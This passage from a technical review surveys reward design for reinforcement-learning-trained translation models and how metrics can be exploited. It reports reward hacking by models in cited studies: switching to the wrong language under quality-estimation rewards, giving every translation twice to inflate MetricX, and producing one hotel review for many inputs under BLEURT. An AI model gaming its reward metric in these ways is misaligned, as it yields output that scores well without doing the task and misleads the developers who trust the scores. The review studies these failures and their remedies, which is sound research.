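| Direction | XML-Match, prompting | Fine-tuned | FormatRL | Content-BLEU, fine-tuned | FormatRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 76.84 | 85.26 | 87.37 | 49.66 | 49.88 |
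| Chinese–English | 82.11 | 83.68 | 86.84 | 56.41 | 56.28 |
| English–Japanese | 67.37 | 84.21 | 88.42 | 39.11 | 39.30 |
| Japanese–English | 80.00 | 82.11 | 87.37 | 52.19 | 52.79 |

On average, FormatRL raised XML-Match by 3.69 points and Content-BLEU by 0.22 over fine-tuning alone. The XML-Match gain amounts to about seven more correctly structured documents out of 190. About one document in eight still had the wrong structure.

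A human annotator also compared 60 English–Japanese pages as they would appear to a reader. The annotator preferred FormatRL's version on 29 pages and the prompting version on 13, and rated 18 as ties. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about one time in fifty. But the comparison leaves out the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning accounts for most of the English–Japanese gain in XML-Match over prompting. So the annotator's preference doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself made the pages better.

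TreeSim ignores the words, so an untranslated copy of the source would earn the full reward if the source and the reference had the same structure. Starting from a model that already translated well and using the KL penalty probably helped prevent this.

### How the choice of reward affected markup

Song and colleagues also trained with several other rewards. They tested both full documents and a simpler version of the data that kept only inline tags. The table shows the average change from the fine-tuned model across the four translation directions.

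| Reward | XML-Match, full documents | Content-BLEU, full documents | XML-Match, inline tags only | Content-BLEU, inline tags only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSim | +3.7 | +0.2 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| Node-chrF | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| XML-Match | +2.9 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| XML-Validity | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −1.4 |
| Content-BLEU | +0.3 | +0.7 | +1.6 | +1.7 |

They concluded from a plot of eight runs that the best way to raise a metric is to use it as the reward. The averages above only partly support this, since training on TreeSim raised XML-Match more than training on XML-Match itself did. This is probably because XML-Match either passes or fails a document. If all eight samples for a difficult document fail, GRPO gets no training signal from them, whereas TreeSim still scores a nearly correct structure higher than a badly damaged one.

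They concluded from the same plot that rewarding validity alone hurt both translation and structure. The averages support the claim about translation, especially for inline tags, where Content-BLEU fell by 1.4 points. But average XML-Match, which measures structure, rose slightly in both settings. Individual results for inline tags ranged from a gain of 4.2 points to a loss of 4.2, so the effect on structure is uncertain.

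Song and colleagues attributed the poor results to validity being independent of the reference. One interpretation is that too many outputs count as valid, including text without any tags and an untranslated copy of the source. If one sampled output has lost a closing tag and another has lost both tags, the second gets the higher reward, although the first is closer to the reference. There is no report that their models learned to remove tags.

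The reward also provided little training signal, because about 95% of the fine-tuned model's full documents were already valid. Training on validity raised that share in only one of the four directions. If each sample had an independent 95% chance of being valid, all eight samples would be valid in about two-thirds of the groups, and the model would have no difference in reward to learn from. In the remaining groups, a poor translation would get the same reward as a good one if both parsed.

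Training on Content-BLEU, which is computed after removing the markup, is the closest available test of whether training on BLEU damages markup. On full documents, it changed XML-Match by +0.53, +1.58, −1.58 and +0.52 points in the four translation directions, a net gain of two correctly structured documents out of 760. The experiment therefore shows no general damage, which is plausible because the reward does not directly reward or penalize changes to the tags.

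However, damage was unlikely under these conditions because the model had just learned to preserve markup, the KL penalty kept it close to that state, and training lasted at most five passes through the data. A longer run without a KL penalty could lose more tags without any change in the reward.

The way BLEU and TER are calculated makes it possible for training on them to damage markup, but no published experiment seems to show this happening, and the effect of a TER reward on tags appears to be untested. Hashimoto and colleagues found a related trade-off in a model that was not trained on BLEU. Letting the model copy from similar existing translations raised its BLEU score but made it less accurate on product names and numbers. Like placeholders, these often have to appear in the translation exactly as they do in the source.

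## How does a model drift into the wrong language?

A model drifts into the wrong language when it sometimes writes in that language during training and the reward doesn't penalize it. BLEU and TER give almost no credit to output in a different script, so training on them is unlikely to cause a complete switch. The risk is much greater with quality estimation (QE), which scores a translation without a reference. In one experiment, training on a QE reward alone raised the share of wrong-language output from 8% to 92%.

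### What wrong-language output looks like

Some outputs are entirely in a third language, such as Korean when the user asked for Chinese. Others repeat or paraphrase the source instead of translating it. A model can also mix languages within a sentence.

Multilingual models had these problems before anyone trained them on metrics. In *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 100 languages, using only sentence pairs with English on one side. They tested it on language pairs it had never seen, such as French–German. It returned one French sentence unchanged. Its "German" version of another began "Les Member States have been consultedés", which combines English words with a French article and ending.

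For language pairs missing from the training data, only 36% of the output was in the requested language, and the average BLEU was 3.97. Further training on machine-generated examples of these pairs raised the figures to 86% and 10.11. Language accuracy and BLEU correlated at 0.93, so BLEU clearly reflects wrong-language output when such output is this common.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation* (2022) traces the problem to wrong-language sentences in the training data and to a vocabulary shared by all languages. Both lead a model to overestimate the probability of a translation in the wrong language. A model may therefore produce some wrong-language output before metric training begins, and the reward then influences whether that output becomes more or less common.

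### What BLEU and TER let through

A Korean output and a Chinese reference share little except digits, punctuation and names in Latin letters, so BLEU is close to zero and TER is around 1 or higher. Any recognisable Chinese translation in the same GRPO group will normally get a higher reward.

Closely related languages are harder to tell apart. Suppose the reference is the Norwegian sentence "Hun sa at vi ikke kan komme før klokken ti i morgen", meaning "She said that we can't come before ten tomorrow".

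| Output | Language | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hun sagde at vi ikke kan komme før klokken ti i morgen | Danish | 0.827 | 0.083 |
| Ifølge henne kan vi ikke komme før i morgen klokken ti | Norwegian | 0.141 | 0.417 |

The Danish sentence differs from the reference in one word. The Norwegian sentence is a correct paraphrase ("According to her…") but scores much worse on both BLEU and TER, so training on either metric would favour the Danish sentence in this pair.

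This is an extreme example, since Danish and Norwegian sentences usually differ more. Norwegian output should match Norwegian references better on average, so training on BLEU is unlikely to turn a Norwegian system into a Danish one. But BLEU penalizes an occasional Danish sentence very little.

BLEU and TER also penalize a single foreign word no more than a correct synonym. Suppose a model can either leave a technical term in English, which matches the reference 20% of the time, or use a translation that matches the reference 15% of the time and is a correct synonym in another 60% of cases. Leaving the term in English scores better on average under both metrics, even though the translation is correct far more often.

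A foreign word is even harder to detect from a corpus average than a whole segment in the wrong language. If ten segments in a thousand each contain one foreign word in 20, a corpus BLEU of 40 falls by less than 0.1.

No published case seems to show a model drifting into another language after training on BLEU, TER or chrF alone. The closest evidence comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. Their main reward compared the sentence embeddings of the output and the reference, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning.

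The embedding model handles both languages, so a mixed sentence can score well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore added a check based on character ranges, which gave 1 for consistent output and 0 for mixed output. They also tested rewards that included BLEU:

| Reward | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| None (model before reinforcement learning) | 0.5593 |
| Embeddings and language check | 0.7164 |
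| BLEU and language check | 0.6375 |
| BLEU, embeddings and language check | 0.6175 |
| BLEU and embeddings | 0.2312 |

Without the language check, the model frequently mixed Tibetan and Chinese, so including BLEU in the reward did not prevent this. But the experiment doesn't show what BLEU would do by itself, because every run without the check also used embeddings. The last row is also puzzling, because similarity ended far below its starting value even though it was part of the reward. Reward hacking should have raised it, so this run may have failed to train properly.

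### Why quality estimation permits a complete switch

The strongest evidence of language drift comes from training on quality estimation (QE) scores, not BLEU. *Mending the Holes*, a March 2026 study from Carnegie Mellon University, used MetricX as the reward and gave it only the source and the output. That input doesn't include the requested language, so an accurate translation into the wrong language can score as well as one into the right language.

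In one example, a model was supposed to translate an English sentence about safety in gymnastics into Chinese. MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, and xCOMET scores go up to 100. Higher is better for both.

| Output | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Korean | 97.90 | −2.36 |
| Chinese translation, given twice | 89.97 | −2.91 |
| English paraphrase of the source | – | −3.08 |
| Chinese translation with added content | 81.06 | −2.05 |

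The xCOMET score printed for the paraphrase, −99.19, is outside the metric's range and is probably a misprint. The best MetricX score went to an over-translation, output that adds content missing from the source. This one added that athletes could concentrate on training and competition without worrying about safety.

The example shows that these errors carry little penalty, but not that they raise the reward, because it includes no score for a correct Chinese translation. The training results in *Mending the Holes* are stronger evidence. The paper reports that an exact copy of the source gets a perfect QE score, and that models trained on QE alone learned to repeat the source in certain language directions. Training LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open multilingual model, on the QE reward alone raised its wrong-language output from 7.67% to 92.43%.

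A smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, exploited a different flaw by giving every translation twice. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and its developers trained it on inputs that join the texts together. The researchers suggest that MetricX therefore treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly. Two larger models did not repeat their translations.

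### How WALAR changes the reward

The researchers' alternative reward, WALAR, adds a language check and a measure of how well the output covers the source:

r = −25 if the output is in the wrong language

r = MetricX + 20 × F1 otherwise

The value −25 is the lowest score that MetricX can give. F1 measures word alignment, that is, which output words correspond to which source words. A program represents each word by numbers from BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model, and pairs words that are similar enough in both directions. The score is then

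F1 = 2 × aligned pairs / (source words + output words)

Suppose the source and the output each have 20 words, and 16 word pairs align. F1 is 0.8, which adds 16 points to the reward. If the output also contains ten invented words that align with nothing, F1 falls to 0.64 and adds 12.8 points. This 3.2-point loss is larger than any difference between the MetricX scores in the gymnastics example. Omissions also lower F1, because the missing source words align with nothing.

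Word alignment doesn't depend on the requested language either, since an English word can align with a Korean word as easily as with a Chinese one. WALAR therefore uses GlotLID, a program that identifies more than 1,600 languages, to check the output's language.

The alignment score encourages a model to leave source words in the translation, because a copied word aligns very well with itself. GlotLID alone was not enough to prevent this, since it could not reliably detect such mixed sentences in preliminary tests. Similar tools have the same weakness. In *Improving Multilingual Translation by Representation and Gradient Regularization* (2021), a sentence-level identifier flagged only about 4% of sentences as wrong-language when 20% of their tokens were foreign.

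WALAR therefore also uses MaskLID, which finds passages in another language within a sentence. It masks these passages before computing the alignment score, so copied words no longer count toward the score. In the 20-word example, if four of the 16 aligned output words are copies, masking leaves 12 pairs and 16 output words. F1 falls from 0.8 to 0.667, and the reward drops by 2.7 points. So a mixed sentence that passes the language check loses some reward but doesn't get −25.

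### Results over 1,414 language directions

The researchers trained three models with GRPO on 254,000 sentences, sampling eight translations per sentence and using a small KL penalty. They then tested the models in 1,414 language directions. The table uses spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts sequences of word fragments, and xCOMET with a reference. Wrong-language outputs received the minimum xCOMET score.

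| Model | spBLEU before | spBLEU after | xCOMET before | xCOMET after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75 | 14.25 | 54.06 | 57.90 |
| Translategemma-4B-it | 16.01 | 16.97 | 63.16 | 66.14 |
| LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca | 17.27 | 19.49 | 64.97 | 71.34 |

They also asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rate LLaMAX's translations from 0 to 100, again with the minimum score for wrong-language output. The average rose from 57.25 to 67.03, where 66 means a good translation with minor problems. Fewer language errors explain only part of this gain. Wrong-language output fell from 7.67% to 4.44%, and if the corrected translations went from zero to about 67, they would account for roughly two of the ten points.

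Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement. In a comparison run, the researchers sampled 32 translations per sentence, kept the one with the highest WALAR reward, and trained LLaMAX on these with the ordinary likelihood objective. This raised spBLEU to 18.82, about 70% of the full gain, but xCOMET reached only 67.27. NLLB-200-1.3B, a much smaller model built for translation, still had the highest spBLEU, at 24.32.

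The researchers also report language consistency, the share of outputs that GlotLID identifies as being in the requested language. For LLaMAX's translations into Swahili, it rose from 83% to nearly 100%. For translations from each of seven languages into all the others, it rose from 89–90% to 92–93%. GlotLID was also part of the reward, so the model could have learned to produce text that GlotLID misidentifies, and these figures would not reveal it.

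### Which part of WALAR prevents which failure

To test the components separately, the researchers trained LLaMAX with QE alone, with QE and the language check, and with the full reward. The spBLEU and xCOMET scores below are for translation out of the seven languages.

| Reward | Wrong-language output | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
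| QE | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| QE and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| WALAR | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human references | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

The language check almost eliminated the drift caused by the quality estimation (QE) reward. The experiments didn't include BLEU as a reward, but spBLEU would have exposed the problem at once, since it fell from 15.73 to 1.47 under the QE reward.

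With QE and the language check, xCOMET improved but spBLEU fell by more than three points. *Mending the Holes* attributes the fall to over-translation, but length alone doesn't explain it. The outputs were 27% longer than the references, yet the starting model's outputs were even longer and scored better on spBLEU. The model may have replaced one kind of excess with another, or a few extremely long outputs may have inflated the starting model's average length.

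Adding word alignment brought the average translation length to within about 5% of the references. On the validation data, raising the alignment weight from 0 to 5 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 18.32. A weight of 20 gave the best spBLEU, 19.71, and 25 reduced it to 16.66. But raising the weight from 5 to 20 lowered xCOMET from 73.99 to 72.53. The researchers chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more for languages with little training data, and because training on one learned metric can inflate the scores of others.

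Native speakers also compared translations from LLaMAX before and after WALAR training, with the order varied so that it didn't identify the system. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the WALAR version in 42% of cases, judged the two equal in 34%, and preferred the starting model in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. These ratings support the reward as a whole, but they don't show how much each component contributed.

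### When another reward outweighs the reference

A reward that uses references can still let a model drift if another part of the reward favours the wrong language. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to produce accurate, readable translations. The reward was the sum of BLEURT, which uses the reference, and an automatic readability score. In English-to-Chinese translation, training with GRPO raised the share of outputs not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%.

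In one English–Japanese example, a trained model answered with a simplified English sentence. It scored 0.99 for readability, because it contained no difficult Japanese words, and 0.57 on BLEURT. Another model's Japanese translation scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT. The English sentence therefore had the higher total, 1.56 compared with 1.09.

BLEU might not have prevented the switch to English. English output would score almost zero against a Japanese reference, but a good translation often scores only 0.2 to 0.4 on a single sentence, so the switch would lower BLEU by less than the 0.59 gained in readability.

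Ichihara and colleagues attribute the drift to the way GRPO adds rewards before normalising them, which gives more influence to the reward that varies more. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. Their method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward before adding them, so both correlations become 0.71. MO-GRPO reduced non-Chinese output to 5.6%. Ordinary GRPO reduced it to 1.2% when the readability score heavily penalised non-Chinese output.

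*Omnilingual MT* also combines two kinds of reward, weighting MetricX and chrF++ equally. Output in a different script would lose nearly all of the chrF++ half, but the MetricX half might barely change.

### Reasoning in another language

Language models that reason before they translate also produce text that the metric never scores. Feng and colleagues had their models write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the translation between another. The reward was 1 plus the translation's quality score if the format was correct and −3 if it wasn't, regardless of the language of the reasoning. They report that the models sometimes changed the language of their reasoning, but this doesn't mean the translations changed language too.

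In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured such a change in mathematics. They trained DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on questions in several languages and rewarded only correct answers. Average accuracy in the five languages other than English rose from 31.2% to 41.9%, but the share of responses in which the model reasoned in the language of the question fell from 19.3% to 1.3%.

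A bonus of 0.1 for responding in the right language raised that share to 81%, while accuracy fell to 32.0%. The bonus failed for Korean, where the model still answered 38.9% of the questions correctly but never reasoned in Korean when it did.

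## Would a learned metric see what BLEU and TER miss?

Unlike BLEU and TER, a learned metric doesn't penalize correct paraphrases. But it barely penalizes a wrong digit or a misspelled name, and it can give high scores to output that BLEU would score very low. In one experiment, a model trained on BLEURT produced the same hotel review for more than a third of its test sentences. Adding a score based on word or character overlap prevents the worst of such output, but it does little about errors that both kinds of score barely penalize.

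### The case for switching

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) note in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that results from the 2021 WMT round suggest neural metrics are less likely than BLEU to treat an antonym like a synonym. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite studies from 2021 to 2023 in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* in which trained metrics agreed with human ratings much better than string-matching metrics did.

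The 2025 round weakened this case, since BLEU and chrF agreed with the raters better than COMET-22 did. Lavie and colleagues also found that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, while baseline metrics that use references did better on single segments. Training usually scores single segments, so the language models' skill at ranking systems is more useful for evaluation than for training rewards.

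Learned metrics are least dependable for languages with little training data. For the 2025 ranking, Kocmi and colleagues correlated the scores that different automatic evaluators gave to the same paragraphs. CometKiwi and XCOMET correlated at 0.709 for Czech–German but at 0.030 for English–Bhojpuri, so at most one of them can be a good guide to quality for Bhojpuri. The organisers used chrF++ for Bhojpuri instead.

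### One translation for every sentence

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training (MRT) to look for faults in metrics. They first trained models with a likelihood objective to translate English to and from German, Chinese or Finnish. They then continued training with one metric at a time as the reward, comparing 12 candidate translations per sentence. If the reward rose while the other metrics collapsed, the metric used as the reward was probably at fault.

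The table shows how much three scores changed for English–German at the point where each run's own reward was highest. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative. BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, and BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text.

| Reward | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
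| COMET | −14.8% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | −100% | +15.0% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −79.8% | −574% |

The BLEURT-trained model produced one German text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and the same text with one letter capitalised for another 386. The text praises a hotel's location and staff twice and includes the non-existent word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). BLEURT scored it 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you". Since BLEURT doesn't use the source, a text that scores well against any reference scores well for any source. BARTScore had a similar weakness, and the German–English model trained on it often wrote "Mallorca!" over and over.

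Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the translation model's training data, which made such sentences easy to produce. They suspect that BLEURT's training data explains the high scores. The fault also depended on the language. For translation into English, a BLEURT reward also raised COMET scores. Using COMET as the reward caused no collapse, although it lowered BLEU for every language pair.

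Stopping training at the highest BLEURT reward would not have helped, because the English–German model was already producing hotel reviews when BLEURT peaked after 5,750 updates. Earlier in the run, BLEURT and COMET had both improved, while BLEU had fallen somewhat.

One remedy is to mix in likelihood training:

L = λ × MRT loss + (1 − λ) × likelihood loss

This worked best with λ at 0.4 or 0.6. The other remedy is to combine BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET. To check for repetition, Yan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the outputs, which is 11.55 bits if all 3,003 are different. The entropy was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone and 11.55 with either combination. But they judged quality with other metrics, and acknowledged that their method can't find a fault that all the metrics share.

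### Wrong numbers and misspelled names

Amrhein and Sennrich looked for faults less obvious than repeated hotel reviews. They used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which applies a metric when choosing a translation rather than in training. A program samples 100 translations of a sentence, uses the metric to compare each with the others, and keeps the one with the highest average score. With COMET as the metric, the program chose one translation in which a musician left his band in 1980 instead of 1970, and another in which the Algerian president Tebboune became "Tebboene".

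In a manual check, 4.4% of numbers were wrong when BLEU chose the translation and 4.6% when chrF++ did. When COMET chose it, 7.2% were wrong with the 2020 version and 16.6% with a 2021 version.

Amrhein and Sennrich also made one change at a time to ordinary machine translations and measured how each change affected the score from the 2020 version of COMET, using two human references. Scores from this version can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

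| Change | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit of a number replaced | −0.041 | −0.019 |
| One letter of a name replaced | −0.119 | −0.113 |
| One letter of an ordinary noun replaced | −0.410 | −0.295 |
| A noun replaced by another noun | −0.496 | −0.509 |
| Source copied instead of translated | −0.472 | −1.350 |
| Unrelated sentence | −1.907 | −2.055 |

A wrong digit lowered the learned metric's score by at most a tenth as much as a misspelled noun did. For German–English, leaving the whole sentence in German lowered it slightly less than getting one noun wrong did. BLEU and chrF, by contrast, were more sensitive to changes in numbers and names than in other nouns.

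Retraining COMET helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich supplemented the 640,000 original training examples with 61,000 that had artificial errors and lowered ratings. When the retrained COMET chose the translations, the match between their numbers and the source's rose from 90.3% to 92.7% for German–English and from 89.1% to 90.2% for English–German. Ordinary beam search, which uses no metric, reached about 96% in both directions. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model underlying COMET represents different numbers too similarly for further training to separate them. If so, placeholders could have the same problem, since they must also be copied exactly, but the experiments didn't include any.

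### Empty and wrong-language output

Zouhar and colleagues tested COMET-22 on output in the wrong language. They took one system's translations of the same English texts into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, and scored each set as if the user had asked for one of the other languages.

| Output | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.655 |
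| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.644 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.862 |
| Unrelated sentence, requested language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Nothing | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

COMET-22 scored Russian output only 0.025 lower than the Ukrainian output it replaced, even though the metric also had a Ukrainian reference. The scores of two sampled translations can easily differ by more than that, so a good Russian translation could earn a higher reward than a mediocre Ukrainian one. Chinese output lost much more, but still scored above an unrelated sentence in the right language. Zouhar and colleagues left CometKiwi out of this test because its score, like the MetricX reward that WALAR had to correct, does not account for which language was requested.

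Empty output is less of a danger in training. It should score zero and doesn't, but GRPO would reinforce it only if it scored higher than a real translation. With COMET-22, it did so for at most 0.3% of the sentences in any language pair. With CometKiwi, the highest rate was 1.5%, for German–English.

Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score to zero for empty output and for any output that a language identifier flags as being in the wrong language. They also advise checking the results with BLEU or chrF.

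Developers may be tempted to run the metric at lower numerical precision to score every sample faster. For English–German, 16-bit arithmetic halved the scoring time on a graphics processor and left COMET-22's results unchanged. But with 8-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor, COMET-22's agreement with human rankings of system pairs fell from 88.5% to 38.5%. Using such imprecise scores as a reward could mislead training even if the full-precision metric were sound.

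### A COMET reward and the names it missed

Zhou and colleagues, who devised the name-matching reward EA-RLVR, also trained Qwen3-8B with a COMET-22 reward, keeping the rest of the reinforcement learning setup the same. The table gives averages for translation from English into ten languages. XCOMET measures quality on general texts, and the last column gives the share of nearly 50,000 other sentences in which the model used an accepted name for a book, film or similar item.

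| Reward | XCOMET | Correct names |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.46 | 20.19% |
| COMET-22 | 78.32 | 18.94% |
| Name matching, with format and length gates | 75.71 | 29.25% |

Training on COMET-22 raised XCOMET by 3.86 points but reduced the number of correct names by roughly 600. The drop is too large to be explained by the choice of test sentences, though another training run might give a somewhat different figure. Zhou and colleagues call this a "fluency trap". A literal translation of a film title can read well even if nobody in the target country knows the film by that name, and COMET-22 evidently didn't penalize this enough. The weakness with names that Amrhein and Sennrich found in the 2020 version of COMET therefore seems to affect training too.

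The name-matching reward improved both measures, but raised XCOMET by only 1.25 points. XCOMET is related to COMET-22, so it may be biased towards the COMET-22 run.

### When a metric has shaped the translations

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference. It occurs when developers evaluate a system with the metric they used to develop it, or with a related one. The interference is direct if developers use the metric to choose among finished translations, as in MBR decoding, and indirect if the metric influences the model's parameters through a reward or the choice of training data.

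Their MBR experiment used 20 samples per sentence from the translation model Tower-v2-7B. These are the English–Chinese results:

| Metric choosing the translation | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| COMET-22 | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Each learned metric gave its highest scores to the translations it was used to select, while BLEU and chrF fell by three to five points. That alone doesn't show which metrics are right, since BLEU and chrF also penalize good paraphrases. But a comparison with human ratings from the 2024 WMT round showed the same distortion, with COMET scores higher than the human ratings justified.

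Switching to a related metric for evaluation doesn't solve the problem. Choosing translations with BLEURT also inflated their COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than choosing them with COMET did. Pombal and colleagues attribute this to the similar data and network designs behind most learned metrics. Language models used as judges were no better. For Chinese–English, choosing translations with one such judge, Prometheus 2, raised their Prometheus 2 rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered their COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

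Indirect interference was milder in Pombal and colleagues' test. They trained Google's Gemma 2B on 80,000 sentence pairs selected by a metric from a pool of 10 million. Each metric tended to give higher scores to models trained on its own selections, but nearly all the metrics scored models trained on filtered data above those trained on a random sample. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which is also indirect but optimises for the metric over thousands of updates.

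A proposed correction called MintAdjust learns to predict COMET's score from those of other metrics, using translations that COMET has not influenced. When COMET has influenced a translation, MintAdjust uses this prediction instead of the real score. On the 2024 WMT data, it ranked translations and systems more accurately than the leading metrics for most language pairs. It presumably helps less if the other metrics' scores are inflated too.

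### Retraining the reward model with the translator

A learned metric can also become less accurate during training because the translations change. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, observed this with a reward model built for Chinese video subtitles. They treated translations by OpenAI's GPT-4o as strong and those by the model they wanted to improve, Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, as weak. For each pair, the reward model learned to minimise

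−log[exp(r_strong) / (exp(r_strong) + exp(r_weak))]

where r is the score it gives a translation. It learned to pick the strong translation 99.5% of the time, but GRPO training on its scores still failed. The reward kept rising, while GPT-4o's ratings stopped following it and the translations contained content missing from the source.

The high accuracy applied only to the original model's output. Training made the translations less like the weak examples that the reward model had learned to recognise. COMET has a similar problem with empty lines, which were probably absent from its training data.

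RIVAL therefore alternates between training the two models. The reward model learns to rank the strong translations above the translator's latest output, with some output from earlier rounds mixed in. The translator then trains on the updated reward. On the subtitles, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 3.13 before training to 3.68 after the second round, then fell to 3.53 after the third. Likelihood training on the GPT-4o translations reached 3.46. GPT-4o supplied both the strong translations and the ratings, so it may favour output that resembles its own.

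The fall in the third round is one reason Li, Yu and colleagues brought back BLEU. They thought ranking alone constrained the translation model too little. They trained the reward model to predict BLEU as a second output, so that it needed no reference when scoring new translations. They didn't use BLEU directly as a reward because references can contain errors and allow only one wording. The results below are for general WMT texts, with three rounds of RIVAL.

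| Training | English–Chinese: BLEU | CometKiwi | Chinese–English: BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.50 | 65.41 | 25.60 | 68.61 |
| Likelihood | 38.77 | 71.39 | 32.22 | 71.88 |
| RIVAL, ranking only | 30.14 | 71.91 | 26.73 | 73.28 |
| RIVAL, ranking and predicted BLEU | 39.39 | 72.60 | 33.42 | 73.61 |

Adding predicted BLEU improved both scores in RIVAL, but adding BLEU to a learned metric lowered CometKiwi in *MT-R1-Zero* and *TAT-R1*. This is possibly because those two studies combined BLEU with CometKiwi itself or its close relative COMET-22, so BLEU reduced the weight on what CometKiwi measures. RIVAL instead used BLEU to supplement a ranking that had its own faults.

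Li, Yu and colleagues report no run with real BLEU as the reward, so RIVAL doesn't show that predicted BLEU works better. Predicted BLEU is itself a learned metric, and a translator could exploit its errors. It also didn't prevent scores from falling on translation from English into German, a language absent from the training. BLEU fell from 27.23 to 25.25 and CometKiwi from 71.53 to 68.74.

### Five rewards at once

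Google combined several metrics from the start when it trained TranslateGemma, a set of open translation models released in January 2026. In *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the Google Translate Research Team (2026) lists five rewards:

- MetricX without a reference, converted so that higher is better.
- AutoMQM, a language model trained to mark errors in a translation, also without a reference.
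- chrF, multiplied by two to bring it to a similar scale. This is the only reward that uses references, which are themselves machine translations.
- A language model that marks passages a native speaker would not have written.
- A general reward model for other abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions.

AutoMQM and the naturalness rater mark particular words, so they can penalize a mistake where it occurs. The training program adds the resulting word-level advantages to those computed for the whole translation.

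Professional translators then marked errors in the output of the largest TranslateGemma model and of Gemma 3, the model it started from. TranslateGemma was better in seven of ten language pairs, about equal in two, and worse in one. This result supports the training procedure as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, because the models had also gone through likelihood training on new data.

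The German results look like metric interference. MetricX's error score for English–German improved from 1.63 for Gemma 3 to 1.19 for TranslateGemma, but the translators found no improvement, scoring Gemma 3 at 2.2 and TranslateGemma at 2.3. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the test texts differed. But Google had used MetricX both as a reward and to select training examples, so MetricX scores are weak evidence of quality here.

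Japanese–English was the language pair that got worse, with its error score rising from 11.6 to 13.4. The team traced this to mistranslated names, which increased despite the use of five rewards, while other kinds of error decreased.

### When a mixture helps

Combining scores helps most when they fail on different outputs. BLEURT scores the hotel review above 0.8, while BLEU scores it near zero. chrF would likewise give a low score to Chinese output when the user asked for Russian. It would also penalize content added to raise a reference-free reward, because the extra characters lower chrF's precision.

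The second score also needs enough weight. If chrF runs from 0 to 1 in TranslateGemma's reward, putting a translation with a chrF of 0.5 into a different script would lower its reward by one point, the same as a one-point worse MetricX score. In the earlier gymnastics example, the MetricX scores of four faulty outputs, including one in Korean, were within about one point of each other. A chrF term of this size could therefore plausibly decide between a Korean and a Chinese translation, though Google didn't report results without it.

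COMET hardly penalizes a wrong digit, and no choice of weights handles this error well. Giving BLEU more weight raises the penalty for the wrong digit, but it raises the penalty for a correct synonym in the same position by the same amount. Changing the weights also can't protect tags that a script removes before scoring.

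## How can simple programs detect these failures?

A program can detect many of these failures by testing each translation for one property at a time, such as whether its tags match those in the source. These tests don't measure quality, and most don't need a reference translation, so developers can run them on every output before, during and after training. When used for monitoring, they don't change the reward, which is still BLEU, TER or another score. Every test misses some failures and flags some correct translations, so a failure rate means little unless developers compare it with the rates for the starting model and for human translations.

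### From instruction tests to translation

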